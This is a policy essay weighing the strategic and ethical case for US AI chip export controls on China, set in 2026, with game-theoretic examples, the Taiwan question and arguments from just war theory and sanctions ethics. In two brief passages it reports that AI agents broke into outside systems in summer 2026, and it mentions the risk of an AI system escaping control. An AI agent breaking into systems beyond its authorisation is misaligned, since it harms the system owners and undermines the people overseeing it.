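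Trump and Xi still held their next summit, in Shenzhen, three days after Washington announced the November rule. Bessent said they agreed there that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump said that both leaders wanted at least minimal safeguards but hadn't discussed definitions. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* later reported that the second round of the AI dialogue was set for 27 November.

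So controls don't make talks impossible. China suspended military and climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, and it suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. Its milder response to the chip rule suggests either that the rule was less provocative or that China had more to lose by breaking off talks.

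It is much harder to say whether the controls made the talks more or less productive. The dialogue came nine months after Trump eased the controls, as one would expect if easing builds trust. But many controls remained, so Beijing may have come to bargain over those. The dialogue also followed a summer of alarming incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, and it took place during a trade truce that both countries wanted to preserve. Easing also does not seem necessary for modest agreements. In November 2024, while the United States was still tightening its controls, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

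None of these agreements limits how capable either country's AI may become. McGuire thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as the relationship currently allows. The controls could greatly affect the chance of a pause but barely affect the willingness to discuss a hotline, so the record of 2026 is weak evidence about q.

### Controls as a bargaining chip

The best evidence that export controls give the US leverage is that they hurt China. Tencent expects the November rule to delay its next models, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says Beijing badly needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and should negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's team. On her account,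 the threat of further controls makes Beijing more eager for good relations.

So far that eagerness has led to a warm welcome for Trump and restraint over trade, but no concession on how far China will develop AI. In the same article, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University says the summit won't change America's choice to compete strategically with China. If many Chinese officials agree with him, they will doubt that any concession would end the controls.

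China has leverage too. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and weapons. Many observers saw this as retaliation for tighter chip controls. China suspended the ban in November 2025, during the trade truce, and has now extended the suspension until 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). It announced the extension only eight days after the American rule. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), a Chinese trade researcher called this a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". But the extension lasts only two months, so China can still threaten to resume the ban soon after the truce expires on 10 January.

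If both countries have leverage, they may strike a bargain over chips and minerals that doesn't limit AI development. Each could lift its restrictions in exchange for the other doing the same, and both could then race with better supplies.

Chatham House doubts that chip controls provide useful leverage in negotiations. It argues that AI developers increasingly make progress through more efficient methods, that smuggling weakens the controls, and that using AI across an economy matters as well as having the best model. It proposes adding limits on large-scale training and checks on who uses advanced models through the cloud, with America and its allies coordinating these measures.

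The article contains little about how Beijing bargains, and Huawei's shortage of memory suggests that foreign chips will remain valuable to China for several years. The argument is stronger as a warning about timing. If chips will matter less to China each year, America should trade them sooner, because it will have less to offer later.

Chatham House also calls recent American policy inconsistent and mercurial. It is concerned about allies that have to plan around the policy changes, but the inconsistency also weakens American leverage over China. Beijing has seen Washington impose controls, relax them and tighten them again within a year, so it could reasonably doubt that a concession would bring lasting relief. If Congress put the controls into law, the threat to keep them would be more credible, but a president would find it harder to trade them away.

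alesziegler's proposal to offer an agreement first and restrict only after a refusal would deal with some of this, since Beijing would know exactly what the controls were for. The existing controls are difficult to use in that way. The United States has justified them mainly on grounds of national security, and it has never publicly offered to lift them in return for limits on AI.

### The security dilemma and the commitment problem

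A security dilemma arises when measures that one country takes to protect itself make another feel threatened. The second country responds in kind, the first takes this as proof of hostile intent, and both end up less safe. The danger is greatest when nobody can tell defensive measures from offensive ones.

Civilian and military uses of advanced AI are hard to separate, as are defensive and offensive ones, because the same chips can run a hospital's software, a cyber defence or an attack. The US says that it is denying China military technology, but China sees an attempt to hold back its whole economy and may conclude that it needs military AI more urgently than before. A restriction that applied only to military users would be less alarming but much easier to evade.

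In a security dilemma, two governments that both want peace may misjudge each other. The commitment problem can cause a war even if they understand each other perfectly, because neither can credibly promise not to use a future advantage.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries are dividing influence worth 100 points. They are equally strong today, and a war would do 15 points of damage to each.

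1. If the laggard fights now, it has an even chance of getting everything, so fighting is worth 50 − 15, or 35.
2. If it waits until the leader has advanced AI, its chance of winning falls to 10 per cent. Fighting would then be worth 10 − 15, or −5, so the leader could offer it nothing and it would have to accept.
3. A peaceful deal that gave the laggard 40 points permanently would be better for both. The laggard would gain 5 points compared with fighting now, and the leader would get 60 instead of 35.
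4. The leader can promise this today, but once it has the advantage, nothing forces it to keep the promise. A laggard that foresees this fights now.

Nuclear weapons change the result by making war much more destructive. If war took 60 points from each side, fighting now would be worth −10, which is worse than getting nothing. The laggard would fight only if it thought living under the leader's domination was considerably worse than getting nothing.

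Sabotage is more tempting. If a cyberattack restored equality but lost the laggard 5 points, the laggard would be left with 45. Even if the attack had a one in five chance of starting the war worth −10, its expected value would be 34. Fear of escalation could still deter the laggard. If it valued a nuclear war at −200, the attack's expected value would be −4. On this reasoning, a restriction that creates a decisive American lead is more likely to provoke covert attacks on data centres than an invasion.

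Goldstein and Salib also warn that merely expecting a leap ahead could lead either country to prefer war now to war later. Their proposed joint laboratory is meant to prevent this. They cite New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, as evidence that rivals can monitor each other. But Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the year after it invaded Ukraine, so such arrangements can fail when relations are at their worst.

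The commitment problem also gives the leader a reason to attack if it fears that the laggard will overtake it. In 1963 and 1964, American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear facilities before the country could test a bomb, but decided against it. A restriction could lower the risk of an attack by making the leader less afraid of being overtaken. Refusing to sell chips is also a far less dangerous way to slow a rival than bombing its laboratories.

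### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. Some critics therefore argue that if China thinks that AI is very important and that America is winning, it has a strong incentive to start a war over the island. On that view, selling chips to China makes nuclear war less likely.

China probably couldn't take over Taiwan's chip factories and keep them running. The factories depend on foreign machines, materials and technical support, and fighting might destroy them. The argument is stronger if China's aim is to deny the chips to America. As long as Chinese companies can buy Taiwan's best chips, a war or blockade would hurt them as well as their American competitors. If controls have already cut Chinese companies off, China has less to lose, while America could lose the main source of its advantage.

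However, China claimed Taiwan long before anyone made AI chips there, and any decision to attack would also depend on nationalism, domestic politics and the military balance. Chinese industry still relies on many Taiwanese chips that the controls don't cover. Easing the controls might give China a little more reason to keep the peace, but it wouldn't remove the main source of the conflict.

A small increase in the risk of a war over Taiwan could still matter, because such a war would be so destructive. The optimist in the earlier example gained 0.031 from a restriction. If the war would lower the value of the future by 0.2, the restriction would cancel that gain by making war about 15 percentage points more likely. If the war would lower it by 0.6, an increase of about 5 points would be enough.

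The most worrying precedent is the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941. The United States had supplied most of Japan's oil and intended the embargo as leverage to end Japan's conquests in Asia. But Japan's leaders calculated that the navy would run out of fuel within about two years. Convinced that time was against them, they attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

China's position today is much less desperate. It has its own chip industry, and its armed forces can operate without Nvidia's best chips. Any war with the United States could also become nuclear. The resemblance would be greater if Chinese leaders believed that superintelligence was a year or two away and that America would certainly get it first.

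### Whether a clear lead deters

Supporters of controls sometimes argue that a clear lead makes war less likely, because the weaker side knows it would lose. OscarD thinks this is possible, but adds that a country far behind might be desperate, or unwilling to lose face by accepting a lopsided bargain. He finds it unclear how the size of a lead affects the risk of war overall.

A country that can already defeat its rival has a good chance of deterring it, but one that will gain that ability in a year gives its rival a reason to act before then. Tighter controls might eventually produce a safer imbalance, but only after a period in which China could see the advantage coming and still act against it.

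From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union stole American designs and built its own bomb as fast as it could, rather than starting a war to stop the American lead from growing. But it did blockade West Berlin in 1948, so even a clear lead didn't deter a serious confrontation. Soviet leaders could expect to catch up within a few years, whereas China would have less reason to be patient if it expected a permanent disadvantage in AI.

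## Security and ethical reasons that do not depend on superintelligence

Governments kept dangerous technology from their rivals long before anyone worried about superintelligence. An AI system that finds flaws in a power grid's software is already dangerous in hostile hands, and one that tracks dissidents already harms them. If such reasons are sound, they could justify a restriction however one expects one's own project to go, so the confidence condition is false as stated. But they might justify only a much narrower restriction than the American chip controls.

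### Military and cyber capability

The official aim of the US chip export controls is to slow Chinese progress in AI that could also have military uses, according to dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that China's doctrine of military-civil fusion channels commercial AI into military and intelligence work (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025). He added that China's manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice the size of America's, so China may be better placed to turn capable AI into weapons. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from the controls he recommended.

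This argument doesn't require confidence in American AI. A country that might have to fight a war wants its opponent to have worse weapons, even if its own are unreliable. The same is true of hacking. American developers have good reason to worry about controlling their own agents, some of which broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, but they can still want to keep equally capable agents away from a hostile intelligence service.

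But both sides can appeal to self-defence. If it entitles Washington to withhold chips, it also entitles Beijing to withhold the metals that American weapons need. Joseph Nye, who ran American non-proliferation policy under President Carter, argues in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* that self-defence is a just but limited cause that doesn't permit ideological crusades.

Chhabra goes further and wants America and its allies to have as large a lead as possible in science, technology and manufacturing as well as in AI. A supporter could defend this by arguing that industrial strength decides long wars, but by that reasoning almost anything a country sells to a rival is a threat.

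### Repression and complicity

A government might refuse to sell surveillance technology because it expects that fewer people will then be under surveillance, though that forecast may be wrong. It might also refuse because it believes it has a duty not to be complicit in repression, whatever the buyer does next.

In *Economic Statecraft* (2018), the philosopher Cécile Fabre gives the duty not to contribute to human rights violations a central place in the ethics of sanctions. According to a review in the journal *Mind*, she argues that people have a presumptive right to trade, including across borders, so a government needs a justification for interfering. One justification is this duty, which everyone has. If a regime uses what it buys to violate human rights, neither the regime nor the companies that supply it can validly complain if sales to it stop.

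Only one of the two reasons weakens if the buyer can go elsewhere. Suppose a security agency wants 1,000 chips to analyse camera footage, and that if an American company refuses, there is a 90 per cent chance that another supplier will provide equally good chips. On average, the refusal keeps only 100 chips from the agency, so its predicted effect is a weak reason to refuse. The duty not to be complicit is as strong as before, because the American company would still be helping to build the system if it sold the chips.

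A rule against supplying the police can stop them from getting what they need, if enough companies follow it. Someone who judges actions only by their results will call one company's refusal self-indulgent, since the people on camera are no better off. If ten companies could each supply the police, each can truthfully say that its own refusal would change nothing, even though the police would get nothing if all ten refused. In practice, a single refusal also has some effect. If the police buy from Huawei instead, another customer goes without those chips, because Huawei can't make enough to meet demand.

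Avoiding complicity is a reason to restrict that doesn't depend on how well American AI will turn out, or even on whether American institutions are better than China's. It is a clear counterexample to the confidence condition, but it supports restricting only security agencies, their suppliers and buyers who are likely to pass chips on to them. It doesn't support restricting a Chinese company that designs medicines. The American rule on rented computing power applies to Chinese companies in general, and since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to provide its models to any company that is majority-owned from China, wherever it operates. Both rules are broader than complicity can justify, because they select customers by nationality rather than by what they do.

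Fabre favours very limited sanctions, aimed at those who are shown by strong evidence to contribute significantly to human rights violations. She thinks that doing harm is generally worse than allowing it, so a government that is unsure what a sanction will do should lean towards not imposing it. The *Mind* review concludes that many existing sanctions would fail this standard, particularly those on goods with both civilian and military uses, such as oil. Advanced chips also have both kinds of use.

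The reviewer doubts, though, that the distinction between doing and allowing harm is so simple for governments. A state that lets its companies trade with a repressive regime is involved in what the regime does, because its laws protect the deals and help to sustain the regime. The argument is especially strong for American chip sales to China, because officials approve the exports licence by licence and the United States takes a quarter of the proceeds from Nvidia's H200. If the chips end up in a surveillance system, the government can hardly say that it merely allowed the sale.

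### Restrictions normally kept for pariah states

The pariah-state argument gives a reason to oppose broad controls even if superintelligence is a century away. alesziegler, who put it forward with less confidence than his argument about a pause, reasons as follows:

1. Countries rarely attack each other, partly because there is a strong taboo against it.
2. A country that breaks the taboo risks becoming a pariah, as Russia has.
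3. Other countries then impose heavy restrictions on trade and investment that they wouldn't impose on a normal member of the international community.
4. The chip controls impose a restriction of this kind on China, which is not a pariah.
5. So China, and any country that draws a lesson from its treatment, has less to gain by avoiding aggression.

He argues that the controls blur the difference between pariahs and other states, and so make it less valuable to avoid becoming a pariah. He doesn't claim that they make China one.

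How much this matters depends on what China expects next. Suppose China would lose 100 points from full economic isolation and has already lost 10 from the chip controls. If it expects no further penalties as long as it keeps the peace, it would still lose another 90 through aggression, so its incentive to keep the peace has hardly changed. But if the controls convince China that there is a 30 per cent chance of full isolation however it behaves, keeping the peace spares it an average loss of only 63. So the argument is weak if the controls remain an exception, and much stronger if China sees them as the start of a general economic blockade.

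The line has never been as clear as it would have to be for the argument to work. Christie, Haydar and Lidén (2022), in *When Are Economic Sanctions Morally Justified?*, point out that governments have sanctioned South Africa for apartheid and North Korea for its nuclear weapons programme, as well as countries that invaded others. alesziegler accepts that the line is partly arbitrary. He notes that the United States largely decides who counts as a pariah, and thinks Cuba is one mainly because of historical accident and the quirks of American elections.

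He argues that AI chips are more like steel or oil, which armies need but which also have extremely broad civilian uses, than like weapons. This is his answer to the objection that governments refuse to sell nuclear material and advanced fighter jets such as the F-35 to many countries without treating them as pariahs. He accepts that such refusals are normal but considers an oil embargo a hostile act.

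Chips are somewhere between oil and nuclear material. They resemble oil in their range of uses, but the controls withhold only the most powerful chips, which is more like refusing to sell the best grade of jet fuel than cutting off all oil. Nuclear material also has important civilian uses, and countries have usually supplied it under inspection. alesziegler accepts that a country may refuse to sell some "military-adjacent" technologies to normal trading partners, so much of the dispute is about whether the best AI chips belong in that category. They plainly would if AI were about to decide wars. His comparison with oil is most convincing if AI remains an ordinary, useful technology, which fits the long timeline he assumes when he makes it.

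### What civilians lose

Chip restrictions also harm people with no connection to the army or the police. A Chinese hospital may have to pay more for a system that reads scans, and a small business may have to use a worse model. These losses are probably modest at present, because Chinese models are only months behind American ones and older chips can run many of them. Christie and colleagues describe much worse harm in Afghanistan, where sanctions after the Taliban takeover crippled the economy and spread poverty without changing how the regime behaved.

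The losses from restricting AI will grow if it becomes as useful as its developers expect. Someone who believes advanced AI will soon cure serious diseases, and who wants to keep it from a country of 1.4 billion people, has to count the patients who would die waiting. Sharing the resulting medicines could prevent many of these deaths, even if the AI remained restricted. So the more a supporter of controls expects from AI, the stronger their duty to plan for such sharing.

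Millar and Tilahun (2026), in *Banning the Worst Excesses of Economic Coercion*, question the old assumption that economic pressure is a humane middle course between diplomacy and war, citing evidence that sanctions can be devastating. Chip controls have done no comparable harm so far, but a government can't excuse them just by saying they are gentler than force.

Hecht (2020), reviewing *Economic Statecraft*, explains when Fabre thinks a government may impose burdens on people. Those who contribute to human rights violations have no right to continue. Others may owe the victims help, or compensation for having benefited from the wrong. A government may impose burdens on people who owe nothing only if this is the lesser evil. Most Chinese AI users owe nothing, so on Fabre's view a broad control must prevent something considerably worse than the harm it does to them.

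The rule of November 2026 also burdens people in other countries, because it requires licences for chips going to Brazil and parts of South-East Asia as well. China's foreign ministry called this interference in its trade with other countries, according to dpa-AFX. Fabre thinks that protecting human rights can sometimes outweigh another country's right to run its own affairs. That defence applies only if the rule actually protects human rights, and it would not cover a rule whose purpose was to keep American companies ahead.

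### Tests from the ethics of war

Just war theory is a tradition of thought about when a country may go to war. Christie and colleagues apply four of its criteria to sanctions: whether the cause is just, whether the harm is proportionate, whether other options remain, and whether there is a reasonable chance of success.

**Just cause.** In modern versions of just war theory, usually only aggression justifies war, though some would add mass atrocities. Christie and colleagues think this standard is too strict for sanctions. Protecting oneself from attack or others from repression could therefore be a just cause for controls, but it is harder to see how beating a competitor could be.

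**Proportionality.** The good that a measure is likely to do must outweigh the harm. Unlike the expected-value formula, which adds up every effect, this test excludes some benefits. Wars have led to great novels and useful inventions, but these don't count in favour of starting one. By analogy, higher sales for American AI companies don't count in favour of controls, but the harm to Chinese patients counts against them. A restriction could therefore be worthwhile by the formula and still be disproportionate.

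The **last resort** criterion requires a government to first try less harmful measures that have a reasonable chance of working. This supports alesziegler's proposal to negotiate before imposing controls. The criterion matters less when the aim is to keep AI from a rival's military. Supporters of such controls can argue that it would be pointless to ask Chinese companies to promise not to help the army, because the government can override the promise.

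Whether a measure has a **reasonable prospect of success** depends on its aim. Christie and colleagues argue that the sanctions on Iraq after its 1990 invasion of Kuwait achieved their aims even though Saddam Hussein stayed in power, because Iraq stopped making weapons of mass destruction and did not attack another country. The table applies the same approach to possible aims of the chip controls.

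| Aim | Prospect of success | Narrowest restriction that would serve it |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken China's armed forces and hackers | Fair for several years, while China is short of good chips | Unclear, because civilian companies can pass chips or models to the army |
| Avoid taking part in repression | Very good, because refusing is enough if sellers check their buyers | Refusing security agencies and their suppliers |
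| Reduce repression in China | Poor, because the police already have systems that work | Unclear |
| Keep the largest possible lead in every industry | Uncertain, and doubtful as a just cause | A broad ban |

Only the first aim gives much support to controls as broad as today's, and that support depends on how often chips or models move from civilian companies to the armed forces. If such transfers were rare, refusing to sell to companies known to supply the military would be enough.

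Nye adds that when a good result depends on a long chain of uncertain events, a government must have a reasonable prospect of success before it acts. He calls a failure to check this "culpable negligence". The chain is fairly short when controls aim to weaken a rival's military, since fewer chips mean fewer or weaker military systems. It is much longer when they aim to make AI safer, because the controls must give America a lead, its government must use the lead for safety, and the safety work must succeed.

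Sanctions law has a similar requirement. *Economic Sanctions and Human Rights* (Steinbach, Gutmann and colleagues, 2023) explains that a measure is necessary only if it can be expected to work, and that its proportionality depends on its actual effects. A control could therefore be justified when a government imposes it but not later, for instance if smuggling makes it useless while it still harms civilians. The government must regularly review evidence about the restriction, but, as with the counterfactual reading of the confidence condition, it doesn't have to believe that its own AI development will go well.

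### The double standard in nuclear weapons

People have argued for decades about whether the five nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty are hypocrites for forbidding nuclear weapons to everyone else. The same arguments apply to a country that builds advanced AI while denying it to others.

Nye defended the treaty in the Taipei Times (2005). He thought countries could accept unequal possession of nuclear weapons if the owners kept them only for self-defence, took special care to avoid using them, helped protect the independence of all states, and reduced their arsenals when politics allowed. In his view, stopping others from acquiring the bomb isn't hypocritical if it follows from an impartial and realistic estimate of the risks. He also thought a country couldn't claim that the risk was its own business, because its neighbours would share the danger and were entitled to reject it.

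Tannenwald, in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, agrees that rules can be unequal if there is a principled basis for the inequality. The treaty's basis is a bargain in which countries without the bomb agree not to acquire it in exchange for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament. She thinks the treaty loses legitimacy when the inequality seems to serve only the powerful. For example, inspections are compulsory for countries without the bomb but voluntary for the five nuclear powers the treaty recognizes, and no institution monitors disarmament.

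Some conservative critics call these complaints a cynical excuse because, they argue, countries decide whether to build a bomb based on their security. Tannenwald replies that countries that don't want one make the same complaints. South Korea, a close American ally, thought it deeply unfair that Washington let Japan but not South Korea enrich uranium.

The American chip controls have a much weaker principled basis than the treaty. China never agreed to them, the United States has promised no limits on its own AI in return, and nobody inspects American laboratories on China's behalf. China can buy some good chips for civilian use, but only while Washington allows it.

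Nye's argument about shared danger is also a problem for people who support controls but fear their own side's AI. If Americans are entitled to refuse the risk of a Chinese system escaping control, people in China are entitled to refuse the same risk from an American one. A government that continues a project it expects to endanger everyone claims a protection that it denies to others. This gives the confidence condition some ethical support that comparing expected values does not. The government could answer the objection by showing that its project is safe, or by accepting limits similar to those it wants for its rival.

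Even so, hypocrisy doesn't always make a restriction wrong. Hecht reports that Fabre thinks a government with a poor record may sometimes still condemn another's conduct and impose sanctions. Refusing to sell a surveillance system can spare people from arrest whatever the seller has done at home. Hypocrisy mainly weakens a government's standing to criticise and its chances of persuading others to join in.

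In *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, Bass considers the main justifications countries have given for acquiring nuclear weapons, including democratic legitimacy and self-defence. He finds most of them badly flawed, and he finds the same of the arguments for keeping many established arsenals. If he is right, a democracy should not assume that its form of government entitles it to a dangerous technology, and a country that lacks the technology has no automatic right to catch up.

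### Relying on a favourable view of oneself

Any argument that one's own side would handle AI better depends on a judgement that people are prone to get wrong. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, an essay by an American supporter of the controls, acknowledges this. It describes American researchers who reason that spreading powerful AI increases the risk of catastrophe, that controls limit the spread, and that everyone should therefore support controls. According to the essay, this reasoning overlooks who keeps the technology, since people may agree that fewer countries should have it without agreeing on which ones. The essay says that Americans often assume the answer is America, and it quotes a saying used by another writer, Zilan Qian, "your butt decides your head", which means that people's position determines what they think.

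This kind of bias can distort a comparison twice. Suppose an American official scores an American lead at 0.5 and a Chinese lead at 0.35. If officials typically rate their own side 0.1 too high and the other side 0.1 too low, the corrected scores are 0.4 and 0.45, which reverses the preference. A Chinese official should make the same correction. A small advantage for one's own side therefore shouldn't count for much, although bias doesn't prove that the two futures are equally good.

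One way to test a case for restriction is to swap the countries. An American could ask whether China would be justified in denying chips to the United States if it were ahead and sincerely believed its own system was better. If not, sincere belief isn't enough, and the American needs to point to a real difference that other people can verify. Nye gives a historical example of such a difference. He suggests that if states in 1939 had debated whether America should invent the atomic bomb, they might have said that either everyone should have it or no one should. But if they had known that Hitler's Germany would get it, they might have approved of Roosevelt's decision to build it first. They could have approved without any confidence that an American bomb would be safe for the world.

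Evidence about conduct is more useful than a general belief in one's own values because outsiders can check it more easily. They can examine a surveillance programme in Xinjiang or the results of safety tests, but a forecast of how an American president would use superintelligence is much harder to check.

### Persuading an open-minded Chinese citizen

A good way to test these reasons is to imagine explaining them to an open-minded Chinese citizen. She might be a software engineer from a village that had no electricity when she was a child. She could say that her government has done more for its people over the past 30 years than the American government has for Americans. She could add that the United States was founded by people with better technology who destroyed the societies already there, which is what many Americans now fear from AI.

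An American might dispute both points, and would probably suspect that propaganda had influenced her. She could suspect the same of the American.

"Our values are better, so we should have the chips" is unlikely to persuade a Chinese critic, because she disputes the premise. "We might have to fight you" is easier to understand, but she will see that her own government could use the same excuse. She might accept that fewer countries should build dangerous AI and ask why China shouldn't be among those that do.

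She has more reason to accept a refusal to supply technology for repression. She doesn't have to believe that America is the better country, only that nobody should help to imprison people for their religion or opinions. She might also accept a restriction based on safety practices, if it applied to American companies too and ended when Chinese companies met the standard.

Requiring everyone affected by a restriction to agree to it would be too strict. A police chief who wants a better surveillance system will never accept a ban on selling it to him, and his refusal doesn't count against the ban. A more reasonable requirement is that the justification shouldn't depend on favouring one's own country, so that a fair-minded person on the other side could see its force even if she wasn't convinced. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* partly meets this requirement. It says that Americans shouldn't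 expect Chinese researchers to support the controls, but still holds that the controls make the world safer. Both could be true, since a policy can benefit people who oppose it.

As a compromise, it also proposes withholding the chips but letting Chinese companies rent plenty of computing power, with checks for dangerous uses. That would reduce the harm to civilians and make it easier to deny computing power only to the police or the army. The essay predicts that China would find the arrangement condescending. The American rule of November 2026 instead restricted large-scale rental by Chinese companies, whatever the purpose.

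People from outside the United States and China may be better judges, since they would live with the result and have less reason to favour either side. An Indonesian might point out that the United States supported the Indonesian army under General Suharto in 1965 and 1966, when the army led the killing of at least 500,000 people accused of communism. A Taiwanese person might be far more afraid of Beijing. They might disagree about which country should be ahead, but both could ask what limits the leading country would accept on its own AI.
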